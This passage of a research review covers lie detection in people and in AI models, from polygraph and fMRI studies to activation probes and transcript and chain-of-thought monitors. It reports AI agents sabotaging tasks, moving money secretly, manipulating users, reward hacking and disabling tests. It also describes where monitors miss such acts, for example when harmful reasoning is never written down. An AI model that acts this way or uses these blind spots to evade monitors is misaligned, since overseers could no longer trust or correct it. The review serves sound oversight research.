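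The results of training also fit this explanation. In one meta-analysis that Levine reviews, teaching people about cues raised their accuracy from 54% to 58%. In another, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% but lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%, which suggests that part of the effect came from making people more suspicious. Levine and colleagues also compared real training with placebo training in useless cues. In the version where real training worked, accuracy was 50% without training, 56% with placebo training and 58% with real training.

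A single cue often separates lies from truths fairly well within one study, but no cue does nearly as well across studies. When Hartwig and Bond pooled 144 statistical predictions in a later paper, the cues recorded in each study correctly separated lies from truths 68% of the time on average, and most of that success came from a single cue. In the recordings that Levine and colleagues used for one of their training experiments, three of the four supposedly valid cues pointed in the wrong direction. The two speakers also differed from each other much more than their lies differed from their truths.

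Levine blames overfitting, in which a statistical rule picks up peculiarities of the examples used to build it and fails on new ones. The remedy is to test the rule on other people's statements, as Garg tested AI probes on unfamiliar kinds of statement. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, which used simulations to examine this literature, argues that publication bias and small studies may also have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

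Because speakers differ so much, knowing how a person normally behaves makes their lies slightly easier to detect. In 21 comparisons that Bond and DePaulo pooled, judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not.

### Getting more from the words

If the little evidence of lying that exists is mostly in the words, reading them more systematically should help. Two established methods for doing this are Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which has 19 criteria, and Reality Monitoring, which has eight. Both are used to look for features that are more common in accounts of real experiences. An assessor might check whether a statement says where and when things happened, reproduces what people said, or describes what the speaker saw and heard.

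Bogaard and colleagues cite a review by the psychologist Aldert Vrij in which tools of this kind sometimes reached average success rates of around 70%. This is far above the usual 54%, but the tasks differed. An assessor with a checklist can study a statement at length, while the judges in Bond and DePaulo's review had to decide immediately. The warnings about overfitting and selective publication also apply to verbal cues.

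Knowing which verbal cues are valid is not enough to raise people's accuracy to 70%. In the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, participants held correct beliefs about 5.5 of 17 verbal cues on average. Those with more correct beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at recognising lies.

A simpler approach is to judge a statement only by how detailed it is. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), which reports nine studies with handwritten statements, transcripts, videos and live interviews. People who used this approach could consistently tell lies from truths, while those who used their intuition performed at chance.

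In the lens model, someone who follows this rule perfectly has an accuracy equal to the cue validity of detail. That is about 0.20 on average, no better than the 0.21 that ordinary judges achieve. The rule can therefore beat intuition only where detail is a better cue than usual, or where intuition does worse than usual. A liar who knows about the rule can also weaken it by inventing more details.

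Invented details are riskier for a liar when someone can check them. Hartwig and Bond describe an experiment in which every participant touched a briefcase, but only some stole a wallet from it. An interviewer knew that the participant's fingerprints were on the case. When the interviewer revealed this at the start, guilty and innocent participants both gave innocent explanations, such as having moved the case to look for something, and judges could not tell them apart. When the interviewer kept quiet about the fingerprints and asked whether the participant had seen or touched a briefcase, many guilty participants denied having been near it, which the fingerprints contradicted.

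Other techniques try to make lying harder. Interviewers may ask for a story in reverse order, which gives liars more to keep track of. In one experiment, this made the differences between lies and truths clearer, and judges became more accurate. Interviewers can also use memory aids that help truthful people recall more, while liars must make up matching details or stay vague.

The approach also worked outside the laboratory. In a 2014 trial by Ormerod and Dando at international airports, which Levine reports, security agents tried to identify mock passengers with false stories. Agents trained to question passengers about the content of their stories caught about two-thirds of the mock passengers, while agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3%.

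These methods succeed by changing what the speaker says or by comparing it with something the speaker does not control. The fingerprints play the same role as an environment log for an AI agent. People seem to discover lies in everyday life in a similar way. When researchers asked people how they had found out about a lie, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually described physical evidence or information from someone else, which had taken days, weeks or months to emerge.

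### Stakes, expertise and the share of lies

Many critics of this research argue that laboratory lies are too trivial. A student who lies about an opinion risks nothing, but a murder suspect might be frightened enough to show it. Some evidence supports the critics. DePaulo and colleagues found that cues to lying were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity, rather than money, was at stake. In 42 within-study comparisons, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were slightly more accurate with motivated speakers (*d* = 0.17).

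But the advantage disappeared in comparisons between studies with motivated speakers and studies without them. The killers' televised appeals involved extremely high stakes, and students still did little better than chance. Police officers have done better with some serious lies. Their accuracy was around 65% in a study of real suspects by Mann, Vrij and Bull, and 67% across 31 groups in another review. These results are a good reason to doubt that 54% applies everywhere, but they are weaker evidence that faces matter, because the officers could also hear the suspects' words. Bogaard and colleagues cite the study of real suspects and say that better lie detectors rely more on what people say than on how they behave.

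Professional experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. In 20 comparisons where experts and non-experts judged the same statements, Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for the experts (*d* = −0.03), who included police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. Across all the studies, the experts were more sceptical, calling 52% of statements truthful against 56% for non-experts. Their accuracy was practically the same once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for differences between studies.

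The most serious objection is that almost all the experiments use half lies and half truths, while most statements in ordinary life are honest. Levine's truth-default theory holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This makes them more accurate on truths than on lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect, so their average accuracy on an even mix doesn't show how they would do with a different one. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from this perspective and examines what the usual half-and-half design implies.

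Street explains truth bias differently, arguing that people make informed guesses rather than falling back on a default. When a speaker's behaviour reveals little, it is reasonable to rely on context, including the fact that most people are usually honest. The two theories disagree about how people reach a judgement, but under both, the half-and-half experiment removes information that people would normally use.

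Changing the share of lies would change the 54%, but would not by itself make faces more informative. Bond and DePaulo also calculated measures of discrimination that do not depend on the share of lies or on how suspicious the judges are, and these agreed almost perfectly with the percentage correct. The share of lies matters much more in practice, because when lies are rare, false alarms far outnumber the lies that judges catch, as they do with probes. If only 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, judges who perform as they do in the experiments will be right about 61% of the time overall, but about 386 of the 391 statements they call lies will be true. Someone who believed every statement would be right 99% of the time but catch no lies.

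## Polygraphs, and how far the human findings apply to models

The polygraph is the closest human parallel to reading a model's activations, because in both cases an instrument records signals other than the subject's words. It measures breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while a person answers yes-or-no questions. Polygraph examiners believe that lying provokes a reaction, such as fear of being caught, and that the polygraph records the physical effects of that reaction rather than lying itself.

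People's bodies differ too much for a reading to mean anything on its own, so a polygraph examiner compares one person's responses to different questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, describes several ways of choosing those questions, and the two most important rest on different ideas.

In a control-question test, the examiner mixes relevant questions, which are about the offence, with control questions, which would make almost anyone uneasy. If a classified file has gone missing, a relevant question might be "Did you take the file home yesterday?" and a control question might be "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" In theory, an innocent person worries more about the control question, while a guilty person worries more about the relevant one. The examiner therefore treats a stronger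 response to the relevant question than to the control question as a sign of deception.

A concealed-information test depends on details known only to investigators and people with direct knowledge of the event. The examiner might ask a burglary suspect whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. A suspect who knows nothing and reacts at random has a one-in-five chance of responding most strongly to the right answer, and a 1-in-625 chance of doing so on all four of four such questions. The test detects recognition rather than lying, so an innocent witness could fail it. It also requires a known event, so it can't be used to screen employees who may have done nothing.

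The control-question test is weak because the polygraph records arousal, which stress, guilt, anger and excitement can all produce in someone who is telling the truth. An innocent suspect who expects to be disbelieved may react more to the question about the crime than to any control question. There is also evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may respond as examiners expect liars to. The setting can also affect responses, just as being in a doctor's office raises some patients' blood pressure.

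### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Across 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, the median was 0.86, and the middle half of the sets fell between 0.81 and 0.91. Seven sets from real investigations had a median of 0.89. Concealed-information tests scored slightly higher than control-question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference was not statistically significant.

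These scores are far above the 0.57 that corresponds to the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's review, although the tasks differed. The polygraph studies mostly used mock crimes and carefully chosen questions, and an examiner usually sees and hears the person as well as reading the chart. Recall also varied widely between studies, from 43% to 100% at a false positive rate of about 10%.

The Council thought the real figures were lower. Laboratory volunteers had little to lose and faced questions about a recent, clear-cut event. In real investigations, examiners often knew the other evidence, and researchers sometimes relied on confessions that the examination itself may have prompted. The Council found no clear evidence for polygraph examiners' argument that high stakes make real liars easier to catch, and high stakes could equally frighten innocent people.

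Government agencies also use polygraphs to screen employees, few of whom are spies. To illustrate why this is difficult, the National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, using a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than it thought polygraphs could achieve.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
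|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the first threshold, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. No such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees, and that a failed test should at most trigger an investigation. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories the Council had studied, later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's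 *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

Supporters of the control-question test claim it is at least 90% accurate. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the research published since the Council's report and found that research quality had changed little and that the Council's conclusions still stood.

### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses changes in blood oxygen to estimate which parts of the brain are active. Its appeal, according to Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) in *fMRI Lie Detection*, is that it measures the thinking involved in a lie, whereas a polygraph measures the emotion that may accompany it. They pooled 23 studies and found several regions that were, on the whole, more active when people lied than when they told the truth.

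The same regions are involved in attention, memory and self-control. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that activity in a region proves a mental process occurred only if no other process activates that region. In one experiment that Farah and colleagues describe, people picked a number and then denied having picked it. Parts of the brain responded more to that number than to others, even when participants only looked at the numbers and said nothing. The scans may have shown only that the number had become familiar or important.

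Published accuracy of fMRI lie detection for individuals ranged from 69% to 100%, but even the best results were fragile. One test caught everyone who had committed a mock crime but also wrongly flagged 67% of those who had not. Another was 100% accurate until participants made tiny finger and toe movements, when its accuracy fell to 33%. Judges refused to admit fMRI evidence in all three US cases that Farah and colleagues discuss.

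Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a brain-scan predictor had learned to recognise lying in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*. They scanned 33 people playing two games with the same payoffs. In both, the player saw two ways to divide some money and recommended one to a partner who could not see the amounts. In the first, the player told the partner which option would earn the partner more, and this claim could be a lie. In the second, the player only stated a preference, so a recommendation could be selfish but not false.

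Lee and colleagues trained a predictor on the first game. Given a new person's average scan for lies and average scan for truths, it correctly identified which was which 78.8% of the time. It did about as well (69.7%) at separating selfish from generous recommendations in the second game, where nobody could lie. Much of what it had learned was therefore unrelated to deception.

They then adjusted the predictor so it could no longer predict choices in the second game. Its AUROC for individual choices in the first game barely fell, from 0.566 to 0.560. It could now distinguish lies from honest but selfish choices, but with an AUROC of only 0.533. This is evidence of a signal specific to deception, but the signal is far too weak to judge a single statement.

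A detector can also learn the peculiarities of the people it was trained on. *Deception Detection from Five-Channel Wearable EEG on LieWaves* used recordings from electrodes on the head. When the same people appeared in training and testing, one model classified 99.94% of short segments correctly. For new people, another model classified 66.7% of whole sessions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.578.

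### Where the analogy with models fails

Someone could argue from the human research that an overseer of AI should read the transcript and ignore everything else. The argument has two premises:

1. Watching a speaker adds little to the speaker's words.
2. A model's other channels are to its transcript what a speaker's face and body are to the words.

The first premise is well supported for faces. The second is doubtful for activations and false for environment logs, which are more like fingerprints than a nervous expression.

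Hartwig and Bond's finding that lying leaves only weak traces in people's behaviour gives little reason to expect weak traces in a model's activations. A facial expression is a by-product of thought and isn't needed to tell a lie, so a lie need not show on the face. Activations, however, are the computation that produces the model's words, and changing them enough changes the answer. If a model represents a fact and then denies it, whatever produces the denial must pass through the activations.

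A lie can be present in a model's activations and still be hard to find. Brain scans also measure the organ that does the lying, though much more crudely, and Lee and colleagues' predictor still picked up selfishness. Smith and colleagues say that detection would be easiest if models had a single feature that activated whenever they deceived, but they expect simpler kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms. If so, a probe trained on one kind could miss another. Even a single feature might be only a by-product of deceiving.

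Models are also much easier to test than people. Researchers can copy a model, erase its memory of the last question and ask it again with one word changed, which an examiner cannot do with a suspect. They can also build test models with known secrets, whereas polygraph researchers, as the National Research Council noted, could not easily run systematic tests on spies and terrorists.

*Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that works rather like a polygraph examination. After a model makes a statement, the researchers ask whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer. They trained the probe on models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it. They set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary responses. A polygraph examiner has only a few control questions for setting a threshold.

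Such tests can give good reasons to trust a channel. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on contextual falsehoods, and the probes also detected politically motivated introspective falsehoods, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest.

### Where the same problems return

Like a brain scan, a probe may detect something that merely accompanies lying. In most fMRI studies, researchers told participants when to lie, and in many AI experiments they tell the model when to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two Llama models. Researchers had instructed the models to deceive in all but 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive responses and all but 122 of the larger model's 2,928. The detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 on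 deception without an instruction, which was too rare to affect the overall scores much.

One plausible explanation is that the detector had learned to recognise the effects of the instruction. Role-play creates a similar difficulty, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that earlier probes failed on characters whose statements contradict the facts. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that basic detectors often fail on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone cannot reveal the lie. An overseer most needs another source of evidence in those cases.

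Reliable labels are scarce for models. Researchers can easily label lies they instruct a model to tell, but these are equivalent to the mock crimes in polygraph studies. The Department of Energy had a similar problem with its polygraph programme. Among the first 2,000 employees it tested, 85 showed a significant response, and all of them then admitted to minor security breaches. Some officials counted these as successes. But the National Research Council had heard that almost everyone with a security clearance had committed such a breach, so employees who passed might have admitted to just as many if questioned. The 85 were probably false alarms if the aim was to find spies.

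A model's confession is not a reliable label either. *Did you lie?* had to discard training examples in which an honest model falsely confessed to lying.

People may also put too much trust in an impressive instrument. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. It worried that officials who believed in the polygraph would relax other security measures. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spent years selling secrets to Moscow, passed two polygraph tests. Farah and colleagues cite a similar concern that interrogators might treat a detainee more harshly after seeing a striking brain image. Overseers could likewise put too much trust in a probe that seems to show what a model is thinking. The evidence for this comes from human institutions, however, and much of it is anecdotal.

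False alarms are a problem for probes too, because the lies they look for may be as rare as spies.

The human research supports requiring evidence that a channel's cues are valid before trusting it. It does not support assuming that channels other than text are useless, since the polygraph performed well above chance. But a good score on familiar cases is not enough, because a detector also has to work on cases that nobody has tested. The Council compared this with airport X-ray machines, which can look highly accurate in trials if nobody tries to disguise a weapon. Confidence that they would find a disguised weapon depends on knowing how different materials appear in the image.

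For a probe, the equivalent evidence would include tests on honest statements made under the same pressures as lies, like the selfish recommendations in Lee and colleagues' second game. It would also include a measure of how much the probe adds to other evidence, which psychologists call incremental validity. The Council found essentially no evidence that the polygraph has incremental validity, despite almost a century of research.

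## How well people and AI monitors read transcripts

How much a probe seems to add depends on how well the overseer has read the transcript. Overlooking "1 skipped" in the invented run would be a reader failure, which a better reader can fix because the evidence was in the text. When the text lacks the evidence, the record has a gap that only another channel can fill.

When readers fail to work out the answer from a transcript, it is hard to tell whether the text lacks useful evidence or they haven't found the right way to read it. If any person or program can reliably work out the answer from the text alone, the evidence was available to everyone who got it wrong. If every reader so far has failed, either explanation is possible.

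### People and a model judging the same transcripts

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. The participants had experience checking AI output but were not domain experts. They could search the web and spent about three minutes on each question. Three to five people answered each question. GPT-5-mini answered each one 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

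Most of the 1,886 questions tested knowledge or reading comprehension, but 306 asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. These came from three collections:

- In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary job, such as booking travel or managing accounts, and may also carry out a harmful side task, such as leaking information.
- In Web of Lies, an assistant discusses factual questions with a person and may argue for wrong answers.
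- In Hidden Agenda, a tutor may be trying to get a person to click a suspicious link, run unknown code or hand over an email address.

Every question was yes-or-no, so random guessing would be right half the time. About two-thirds of the transcripts in each collection were deceptive, so always answering "yes" would do better. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Xu and colleagues' 184 test transcripts. Its last column assumes that these had the same share of deceptive transcripts as the full collections.

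| Transcripts | Answer options | Chance | Individuals | Majority vote | GPT-5-mini | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 2 | 50% | 43.8% | 42.2% | 57.8% | 67% |
| Web of Lies | 2 | 50% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 81.7% | 67% |
| Hidden Agenda | 2 | 50% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 81.7% | 64% |

On the sabotage transcripts, neither the people nor the model clearly did better than chance. The people's majority vote was right on 27 of 64 and GPT-5-mini on 37, and random guessing would give a score in that range more than 80% of the time. If two-thirds of the 64 agents were saboteurs, the majority vote must have cleared at least a third of the saboteurs, because it was right only 27 times.

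People did much better at spotting manipulative tutors than they did on Web of Lies. The majority judgment about the tutors was correct for one more conversation than the model's. On Web of Lies, people beat the "always yes" rule by only about six points, even though they could look up the facts.

Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the labels. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena run as innocent if the agent finished its ordinary job but not the side task. That would include an agent that tried to sabotage the job and failed, which a reader could fairly call suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, a different model wrote most of each innocent conversation, and readers may have noticed the change of style.

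The SHADE-Arena scores also understate how well a monitor could do with a full transcript. Xu and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning because it made deception too easy for both people and models to detect, so the readers saw only the messages and actions.

People and GPT-5-mini tended to miss different things. People caught sabotage that resembled everyday fraud, such as manipulation on social media, while GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that an agent had allocated the wrong amount of money. A reader can find a wrong amount just by comparing the agent's action with its instructions, so missing it is the reader's failure. In Hidden Agenda, people caught tutors who steered the conversation towards an email address, and the model caught suspicious links presented as educational resources.

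These patterns suggest that people and models could make up for each other's mistakes. Either the human majority vote or the model, or both, was right on 79.7% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts, far more than either alone. But that figure would be about 76% even if their errors were unrelated, so most of it doesn't require special skill from either. An overseer would also have to know which to believe when they disagreed.

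### Why people rarely corrected the model

Combining people with GPT-5-mini barely helped. Across all the question types in this part of the study, the best combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The study had too little statistical power to show whether that gain was real.

One reason is that people were right and the model wrong on only 85 of 952 questions, so people had few chances to help. Deception questions made up 28 of those 85, a larger share than they made up of the full set. Xu and colleagues sent people the questions on which the model reported low confidence, but this caught only nine of the 85. On the deception questions, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The best of 39 ways of measuring its confidence had an AUROC of 0.523, where 0.5 is chance. At least with this model, then, a monitor's reported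 uncertainty is a poor way to choose transcripts for human review.

People also deferred to the model when they saw its answers. In one version of the experiment, participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where its confidence was low. This raised their accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model's own answer was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain that could be due to chance, and they still adopted the model's suggestion 61% of the time. People tended to check a suggestion when that was easy, such as when it pointed to a passage in a long story, but used it as a shortcut on tedious questions.

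The suggestions may still have been useful for judging deception. On the 17 deception transcripts in this part of the study, the majority of unaided readers was right nine times, and the majority of readers who saw the suggestions was right 13 times. When a correct suggestion changed people's verdict, the assistant had been deceptive, and the suggestion made them look again at something they had dismissed. This only helps with transcripts the model flags, because deception the model misses goes undetected if nobody else reads the transcript.

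Xu and colleagues also tried having GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, answer those it had high confidence in, pass the others to people and then assemble a final answer. This helped with reading comprehension and with questions that required looking up several facts. On deception, the paper's summary reports no gain, but its detailed results show that all 17 final answers were wrong, when random guessing would have got about eight right.

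The method failed because GPT-5-mini broke the conversation's topic into smaller questions, instead of breaking down the question about the assistant's behaviour. In one transcript, a tutor talked about gardening while trying to get a person to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about spreadsheets and payments. Its confidence was high on all of them, so none went to a person. Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of the transcript fits its stated goal. They have not tested this, and it might miss a plan that looks suspicious only as a whole.

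### Reading the chain of thought

When a transcript includes the model's reasoning, a language model can often find simple misbehaviour by reading it. Existing monitoring tests have become too easy for such models, according to *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, which introduced five harder tasks. A later version, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has nine tasks. Human reviewers and frontier monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance on these nine tasks.

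In an earlier account of the nine tasks, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compare three methods. GPT-5.2 read the text with a description of the task, and sometimes a few examples. A word-frequency classifier learned from many labelled examples which words went with which answer. Probes learned from similar examples but used the activations of the model being studied. To get reliable labels, the researchers usually reran that model many times. For instance, they counted it as about to stop reasoning only if it soon stopped in at least 45 of 50 continuations.

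The table describes eight of the tasks. Most scores are recall multiplied by the share of negative cases correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.25, perfect answers score 1, and always answering "yes" scores 0. "New data" means that a method was tested on a different subject from the one it learned or was tuned on.

| What the monitor has to work out | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | Trained classifiers far ahead of GPT-5.2 | Same, with GPT-5.2 worse than guessing |
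| Will a frustrated model issue a command to delete itself in its next reply? | Two kinds of probe ahead | Same |
| Will this reasoning make the model report more or less confidence than usual? | Nothing above 0.48 | Everything near chance or below |
| Did the model agree with a user only because the user stated an opinion? | GPT-5.2 0.83, linear probe 0.81 | Both near chance; word frequencies declined least |
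| Did the model defer to an answer attributed to a Stanford professor? | GPT-5.2 0.77, probes 0.60–0.66, word frequencies 0.65 | Best probe 0.67, GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46, word frequencies 0.40 |
| Is this answer unusual for this model? | GPT-5.2 ahead of the probes | Most methods barely above chance |
| Is this reasoning longer or shorter than the model's average? | GPT-5.2 and one kind of probe ahead | Same |
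| How undecided is the model partway through? | Best probe explained 42% of the variation, GPT-5.2 25% | Everything worse than predicting the average |

The ninth task was to shorten a chain of thought by choosing which earlier sentences to keep, without changing how the model behaved. No method did this particularly well.

The first task shows most clearly that a strong reader can miss evidence in the text. Models often repeat themselves before they answer, and one rechecked its solution to a puzzle about ice-cream flavours 13 times without changing it. On new data, GPT-5.2 predicted that the reasoning was about to end in 93% to 100% of cases, when the true share was half. The word-frequency classifier did much better using only the words in the text. Probes also did well, with AUROCs above 0.90, but their results alone couldn't show whether GPT-5.2 had misread the text or the text lacked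 the evidence.

The comparison favours the trained methods, because each training set for the first task had 46,160 examples, while GPT-5.2 was given a handful at most. Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that word counts or probes are better monitors, and they think another model or prompt might do better. Some of the difference also came from each method's threshold for yes-or-no decisions. On the self-deletion task, GPT-5.2 ranked conversations about as well as the probes did, but its yes-or-no decisions were worse.

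Good results on familiar data can also be misleading. On the question about users' opinions, models that gave in to the user were usually more undecided from the start. A measure of indecision alone had an AUROC of 0.83 on new data, so a method that appears to detect flattery may be detecting indecision instead. In early versions of the professor task, some of the professor's answers were wrong, so GPT-5.2 could check whether the model had answered correctly, and its AUROC was above 0.96. The task became hard once the professor's answers were always right.

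For other tasks, the transcript may lack information the reader needs. In 77% of its answers, Qwen3-32B, the model in most of these tests, said that someone should report a younger sibling for shoplifting. A single chain of thought may not show whether its conclusion is the model's more common answer or its less common one. Running the model 200 times shows this directly, as the 200 attempts do in the invented example.

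The ICML version also tested an AI agent with interpretability tools. No method was best across the tasks, but a combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven. The researchers chose tasks that language models found difficult, and most of these tasks don't resemble real deployments, so the results can't show how often a monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour, such as skipping a failing test.

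People also misjudge how the steps in a chain of thought are connected. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked participants which step had influenced a later one, and determined the right answer with counterfactual measurements. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. Readers may have overlooked clues, or the text may not contain enough information to identify which steps mattered. In either case, a plausible story about how a model reached its answer is weak evidence that the model reached it that way.

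### Handing the reading to models

A company with 10,000 runs a day would need about 63 people working eight-hour days, or 500 hours of reading, to spend three minutes on each transcript. Three minutes was not enough for Xu and colleagues' participants to recognise sabotage. If each transcript took an hour to read, the company would need 1,250 people.

Longer transcripts are also harder to follow. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in chains of thought complained that the text was long, repetitive and badly organised. They lost track of the argument when the model corrected itself or jumped to a new idea. Some checked individual steps on the web, and one wanted a tool that would review every step and flag possible errors.

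AI monitors do most of this reading, including the chain-of-thought monitors and code-reviewing agents that OpenAI uses. Unlike people, they don't get bored. In Xu and colleagues' study, even a small model was more accurate than people on most kinds of question. But an AI monitor may share blind spots with the model it monitors, and deceptive text can mislead it.

AI monitors work well on short, clear-cut cases. *EvilGenie* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for cheating on programming-contest problems. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. The paper predicts that larger programs will be harder, and cites earlier work in which AI judges did substantially worse on them. People can also agree on short transcripts. Three software engineers reviewed coding transcripts for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026)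 and agreed closely (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The transcripts in the final collection averaged about 26 messages.

AI monitors are weaker at judgments that depend on many steps of a long run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 200 cases. The models agreed well with the annotators about whether an agent had read files it shouldn't have, damaged its environment or used too many resources. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action through a long log and work out the combined result. An agent that broke a rule in one step and hid the consequences in another would pose a similar problem.

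A second AI reader is only a partial check on the first, because both can agree on a wrong verdict. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. The researchers then collected human verdicts on a small set of deliberately difficult runs. The two models agreed on 23 of these, but the human verdict differed from theirs on five of those 23. The rate of disagreement would be lower on ordinary runs, and the people may sometimes have been wrong.

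Human checks can depend on AI. For *HACKTRACE* (2026), an independent annotator labelled 305 coding runs without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The annotator chose the same category as the judge in 78.5% of cases, and most disagreements were between similar kinds of cheating. The annotator made every final decision, but a language model helped interpret the code. If that model and the judge misread a program in the same way, the annotator could confirm the judge's mistake. This is a realistic worry because people often adopted wrong suggestions in Xu and colleagues' study.

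Records other than the transcript, such as a probe's scores, might help human reviewers notice what they miss in the text, but no published experiment appears to have tested this by giving people a transcript with and without such a record. *AuditBench* (2026) describes the nearest thing, an auditing game in which teams of people use auditing tools to find a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. These games require available auditors, and researchers can't repeat them once the auditors know the answer. They also test how well people investigate a model rather than how well they judge a finished transcript. Denamganaï tested tools that turn activations into sentences, but used a language model in place of the human monitor. That model had access to information that a person would never see, so its score is at best an upper limit on what a human reader could gain.

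## What written reasoning leaves out

Some facts never reach the transcript. In the invented run, the agent might switch off the leap-year test after writing only "run the tests again". How often models leave out something important depends on why they write down their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explained that models have to reason in writing on hard tasks and tend to do it on easier ones too. The paper, whose contributors included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, recommended monitoring this text alongside other safety methods, but warned that the opportunity to do so might not last.

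### Why models reason in writing

According to the argument from necessity, models must write down long chains of reasoning because of how they compute. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, produces each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. A late layer's result can't return to an early layer unless the model writes it as a token and reads it back. If, for illustration, a model had 100 layers and each could do one step of an argument, it could do about 100 dependent steps before it had to write something down. For anything longer, it would have to use the text as working memory.

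The simpler argument is that models often write out plans from habit, though they could have carried them out silently. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing it.

Models need to write out less of their reasoning if they become able to do more steps internally, either because they are more capable or because developers change the architecture. They can also lose the habit of writing it out without any gain in ability, for example if training rewards short reasoning or the model learns that someone is reading. Even when a task requires written reasoning, the text may cover only the innocent part of the work. The text may also drift away from readable language, although Korbak and colleagues expected people to be able to follow most of it because models learn a strong habit of ordinary language from their training text.

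The distinction matters when a monitor finds nothing. Switching off a test takes one short edit, so the agent in the invented run could do it without reasoning in writing. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the agent meant no harm. It is stronger evidence against a harmful plan too complicated for the model to work out silently. Korbak and colleagues thought that many, but not all, of the most severe harms would require such planning, especially harms that involve avoiding detection. They also couldn't tell how much of monitoring's success so far came from models needing to reason in writing and how much from their tendency to do so.

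METR argued in August 2025 that a chain of thought can be informative without being a faithful account of how a model reached its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Every record of an agent is partial, including the activations from any one layer, so they judge a record only by whether it helps people identify what matters, such as whether an action will cause harm. If an agent writes "the leap-year test is unreliable, skip it" when the test is sound, the explanation is false, but a reader still learns that the agent skipped the test on purpose.

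Experiments support this view. When METR let monitors read GPT-5's reasoning, the share of hidden side tasks they caught rose by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. But monitors already caught it very often without the summaries, which left less room for improvement.

### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

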